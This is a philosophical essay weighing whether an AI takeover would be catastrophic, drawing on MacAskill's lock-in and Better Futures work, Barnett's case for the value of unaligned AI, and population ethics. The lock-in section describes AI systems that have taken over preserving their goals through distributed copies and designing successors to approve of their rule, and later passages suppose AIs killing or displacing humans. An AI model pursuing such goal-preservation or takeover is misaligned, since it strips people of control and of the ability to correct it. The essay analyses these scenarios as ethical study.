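Human tyrannies end partly because tyrants die and can't choose what their successors will value. The philosopher William MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) explains how AI could remove these limits. It uses the definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of civilisation is locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome is very uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. A locked-in feature can still change over time. For example, a society could be locked into a cycle of booms and busts.

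Suppose the world's dominant power wants its constitution to last for ever. According to MacAskill's summary of their argument, it could:

1. Train an AI system that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. Put that system in charge of the country, or build every military and police robot to obey the constitution.
3. Store copies of the system in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy it.
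4. Reload the original to check whether the systems now in charge still have the same goals.

The last step would be like letting the US Supreme Court ask James Madison what he meant in the Constitution. AI systems that had taken over could use the same method to preserve their own goals. They could also design later generations to approve of their rule, so there might be no rebellions to suppress.

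The first step requires a reliable method for giving an AI system a specific goal, but the bad-goals premise rests partly on the claim that nobody has such a method. An AI system could avoid this problem by copying itself exactly, but exact copies might handle new situations poorly, and each attempt to improve them could change their goals.

The regime would also have to survive for an extremely long time. If it had a 0.1% chance of collapsing each century, it would have less than a one in 20,000 chance of lasting a million years. For an even chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to average about one in 14,000 per century. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable until the ball settles. He expects the risk of collapse to fall because a global power would have no outside rivals, and a society that had discovered nearly everything would face no more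 upheavals from new technology.

This is plausible but untested. Karnofsky called his own discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in the Cold Takes essay *Weak point in “most important century”*.

However, the loss of human control could last much longer than any particular AI system's goals. If a system that wanted paperclips lost power after 1,000 years, other AI systems would be more likely than humans to replace it. And if humans were extinct, a change in which system held power would not bring them back. The lock-in of goals matters more for whether the *whole* future would be bad, since a civilisation that began with worthless goals could later adopt better ones.

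### Could AI successors make the future good?

*The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, by Matthew Barnett, argues that AI systems that killed everyone would probably go on to build a civilisation, whereas an asteroid that did so might end civilisation. Barnett agrees that human extinction would be a disaster for the people alive at the time. But he argues that saying extinction by AI would destroy nearly all future value assumes that an AI civilisation would be worth much less than ours.

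MacAskill agrees that the claim requires comparing two civilisations. He thinks that even if an asteroid killed us all, our part of the universe might not stay empty. If most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle here at about 50%. Taking both chances as 50%, the probability that nobody would replace us is 25%.

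Barnett argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) that a total utilitarian has no clear reason to prefer a human civilisation. Total utilitarians want as much wellbeing as possible, regardless of who has it. If AI systems are conscious and get what they want, their satisfaction counts as much as ours. This could be true even if what they want seems pointless to us. A person's desire for a luxury watch isn't obviously nobler than an AI system's desire for a paperclip, and satisfying either desire might make someone happy.

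This depends on AI systems being conscious. Barnett thinks they probably would be, because consciousness seems to have evolved more than once. Many people believe octopuses are conscious, although our last common ancestor with them was a primitive flatworm that lived over 500 million years ago. Many theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, not by what the mind is made of. But philosophers and scientists still disagree about these theories, and if the theories are wrong, a thriving AI civilisation might contain no experience.

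Barnett also doubts that humans would do much better than AI systems by utilitarian standards. People mostly want good things for themselves and their families, and few want to fill the universe with happy beings. When people create other conscious creatures in large numbers, they usually do so for food. AI systems trained on human writing might share many human moral ideas, and some might act on them more consistently than humans do.

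Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom Barnett quotes, thinks this sort of optimism comes from comparing AI systems to our children. He thinks it is just as realistic to compare them to the corporations we create, and to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in search of profit.

Another reply is that most of the value in a very large future would come from beings created in order to have good lives, rather than from satisfaction as a by-product of other activities. Suppose a civilisation has 100 units of resources, and each unit produces one unit of wellbeing in ordinary use but 1,000 when used to create the best possible lives.

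| Share spent on creating good lives | Wellbeing from that share | Wellbeing from everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 99 | 1,099 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 99.9 | about 200 |

If humans would devote 1% of their resources to creating good lives and AI systems only 0.1%, the human future would be more than five times as good, even though both civilisations would use almost everything for something else. People who make this reply point out that we know at least some humans care about creating good lives, while we don't know whether any AI system would. They also expect that, after long reflection, thoughtful humans would agree more with one another than with AI systems.

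Barnett answers that happiness counts just as much if someone pursues it selfishly, so ordinary consumption could be a major source of value. He also thinks that an AI civilisation could be much better or much worse than ours and that we have no more reason to expect one than the other, so he recommends suspending judgement. This seems a good objection to being confident that an AI future would be worthless, but it gives us no reason to expect the future to go well. If the earlier premises are true and the systems' goals are about as bad as extinction by human standards, Barnett's remaining hope is that the systems themselves would be happy.

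If AI systems can have good lives, they can presumably also have bad ones, and a civilisation full of suffering could be worse than an empty universe. Moral concern for AI systems could therefore make a takeover seem much better or much worse. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) treats misaligned takeover, like extinction, as a future of roughly zero value. A critic objects in *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* that one of the series' models doesn't allow futures to have negative value, although we can easily imagine producing such futures.

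Some people reject the comparison because they value humanity for its own sake. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes a "humanity forever" view, on which a future run by AI successors might seem to contain nothing we care about, even if those successors reflected deeply on morality and did nothing offensive. The opposite view is that a great future has to be radically different from humanity today, which the thread associates with Dan Faggella's idea of a "worthy successor". Barnett considers a preference for our own species arbitrary. But people can care especially about humanity, as they do about their families, without claiming that everyone else matters less from an impartial point of view.

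### Is it a loss if future people never exist?

If AI systems killed eight billion people and prevented a trillion more from ever living good lives, a total utilitarian would count the trillion missing lives as by far the larger loss. But some philosophers don't think the world is worse just because happy people never come to exist.

One way to deny that a future without humans would be a catastrophe is to hold that we have reason to make people's lives better, but not to create people so that they can enjoy good lives. Thorstad cites Jan Narveson and Johann Frick for this view. It implies that failing to create a trillion people deprives none of them of anything, because they never exist.

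Barnett accepts that the eight billion deaths would still be terrible, but adds that nearly everyone alive today will die within several decades anyway unless someone finds a way to extend human life. He thinks human extinction wouldn't be far worse than those deaths. Many people find this hard to accept, partly because ordinary deaths leave behind children, communities and unfinished projects that others can continue, while extinction would end those too.

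This population-ethics objection is much stronger if the takeover is gentle. For example, AI systems might look after everyone alive today while people gradually stop having children because they prefer the company of machines. Nobody would die early or suffer. Someone who sees no value in creating happy people might find little wrong with this, but a total utilitarian might consider it an enormous loss unless the machines had good lives of their own.

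The objection is weaker if people continue to exist under AI rule. People who think there is no reason to create happy lives usually still think it is wrong to create miserable ones, so they could object strongly to a future in which AI systems kept billions of people in poverty.

Thorstad also mentions the philosopher David Benatar when discussing the possibility that our descendants will suffer. If human lives were bad enough on the whole, it might be better for humanity to end. But this wouldn't make a takeover good, because AI systems could fill the universe with other beings that suffer.

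### Would a small share be enough?

AI systems might care about us a little, even if they cared about other things much more. As *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* recounts, Christiano argued that this was quite plausible, because humans are somewhat nice to animals. Nate Soares disagreed in a long exchange with him, and Yudkowsky later published a post called *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*. (An ASI is an artificial superintelligence.)

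AI systems that cared only a little about people could still leave them with a lot of energy. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so a trillionth of them is at least a tenth of a star. Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light, so a tenth of the output of a star like the sun would give people over 100 million times as much energy as Earth receives now.

Sceptics can accept this arithmetic but doubt that a system would care about us in the right way. Someone who likes cows might want to satisfy the cows' own desires, or might just enjoy seeing cows in a field and breed them to look prettier. An AI system might likewise be fond of humans but prefer to replace us with creatures that seem better to it. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds the worry that value is fragile, so a system missing even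 one crucial human desire would still probably cause a catastrophe.

A system could also care about us in the right way and still kill us, perhaps because it expects people to resist a takeover. Or several AI systems might fight one another and destroy us in the process. But AI systems might also leave us something without caring about us at all. Bales suggests that if humans had weapons that were destructive enough and could survive a first attack, AI systems might decide that Earth wasn't worth the risk.

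The comparison with animals gives a reason to think some people might survive, but it is weak evidence that they would live well. We spend money on protecting animals, but we also keep billions of them on factory farms because we value the meat more than their welfare.

Suppose that people do keep Earth and live well there. The verdict still depends on the standard:

| Future | For people alive at the start | For human self-government | For total wellbeing |
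|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems kill everyone, and their successors feel nothing | Disaster | Lost | Nearly all lost |
| AI systems kill everyone, and their successors flourish | Disaster | Lost | Perhaps no loss |
| People flourish on Earth, and unfeeling AI systems use the rest of the galaxy | Good | Kept on Earth only | Nearly all lost |
| People control the galaxy but use only Earth | Good | Kept | Nearly all lost |

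A total utilitarian would consider the third future almost as bad as the first, since the people on Earth would have a tiny fraction of the wellbeing that the galaxy could support. Many others would call it good. They might think a flourishing world doesn't become a catastrophe just because someone else is using distant stars, or that extra happy people add less and less value once there are billions of them.

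The total utilitarian would also consider the fourth future nearly a total loss, even though it involves no takeover. If a future is catastrophic whenever it falls far short of the best possible one, then humans could cause a catastrophe by staying on Earth.

### Would humans do better?

MacAskill's *Better Futures* argues that even a future free of today's most obvious problems might be worth far less than the best one we could achieve. One of its essays, *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), written with Fin Moorhouse, gives MacAskill's own estimate that if humanity survives, we should expect a future worth about 5% to 10% of what it could be.

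People with different values may agree much less once they have the power to get exactly what they want. Today, someone who values pleasure and someone who values satisfied preferences can both support better hospitals. With far more advanced technology, the first might want to create beings in a state of undifferentiated bliss, and the second might think that such beings had lost most of what makes life good. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who set off from the same place will still be close together after ten metres, but they could be very far apart after 100 miles.

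AI Impacts includes this argument in its list of arguments that AI is an existential risk. A utilitarian, a deep ecologist and a Christian might support many of the same policies now, but each might regard the others' ideal future as a radical loss. The risk of such a loss would remain even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

Greater wealth and wiser advice might not solve the problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that billionaires give away only about 6% of what their wealth could earn in a year. People could ask superintelligent advisers what is right, but they might choose advisers who agree with them or ignore answers they dislike.

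Trade is more promising. Suppose most people want a pleasant society much like ours, and a minority are total utilitarians. If the majority had the Milky Way and the minority had all the other galaxies within reach, both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Misaligned AI systems could in principle make a similar bargain with us, but they might have little reason to do so once they had taken control.

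These estimates make the difference between a human future and an AI future look smaller. *Better Futures* illustrates this using an example with an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe and a future worth 10% of the best one if we do. Eliminating all the risk of catastrophe would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best future's value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%. So even if an AI takeover destroyed all the value we should expect, most of the possible value might have been lost without a takeover.

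But losing 10% of an enormous amount of value would still be terrible by almost any standard. The calculation also leaves out the deaths or loss of freedom that a takeover might involve. If an AI future could be worse than nothing, the difference would be larger than calculated.

Another advantage of human control is that people could change their minds. If we decided after long reflection that AI successors would make better use of the galaxy than we would, we could build them carefully and hand it over. If we had already lost control to AI systems, we probably couldn't take it back. But this advantage depends on people keeping their options open, and a dictator with obedient AI systems could lock in bad values as thoroughly as any AI system could.
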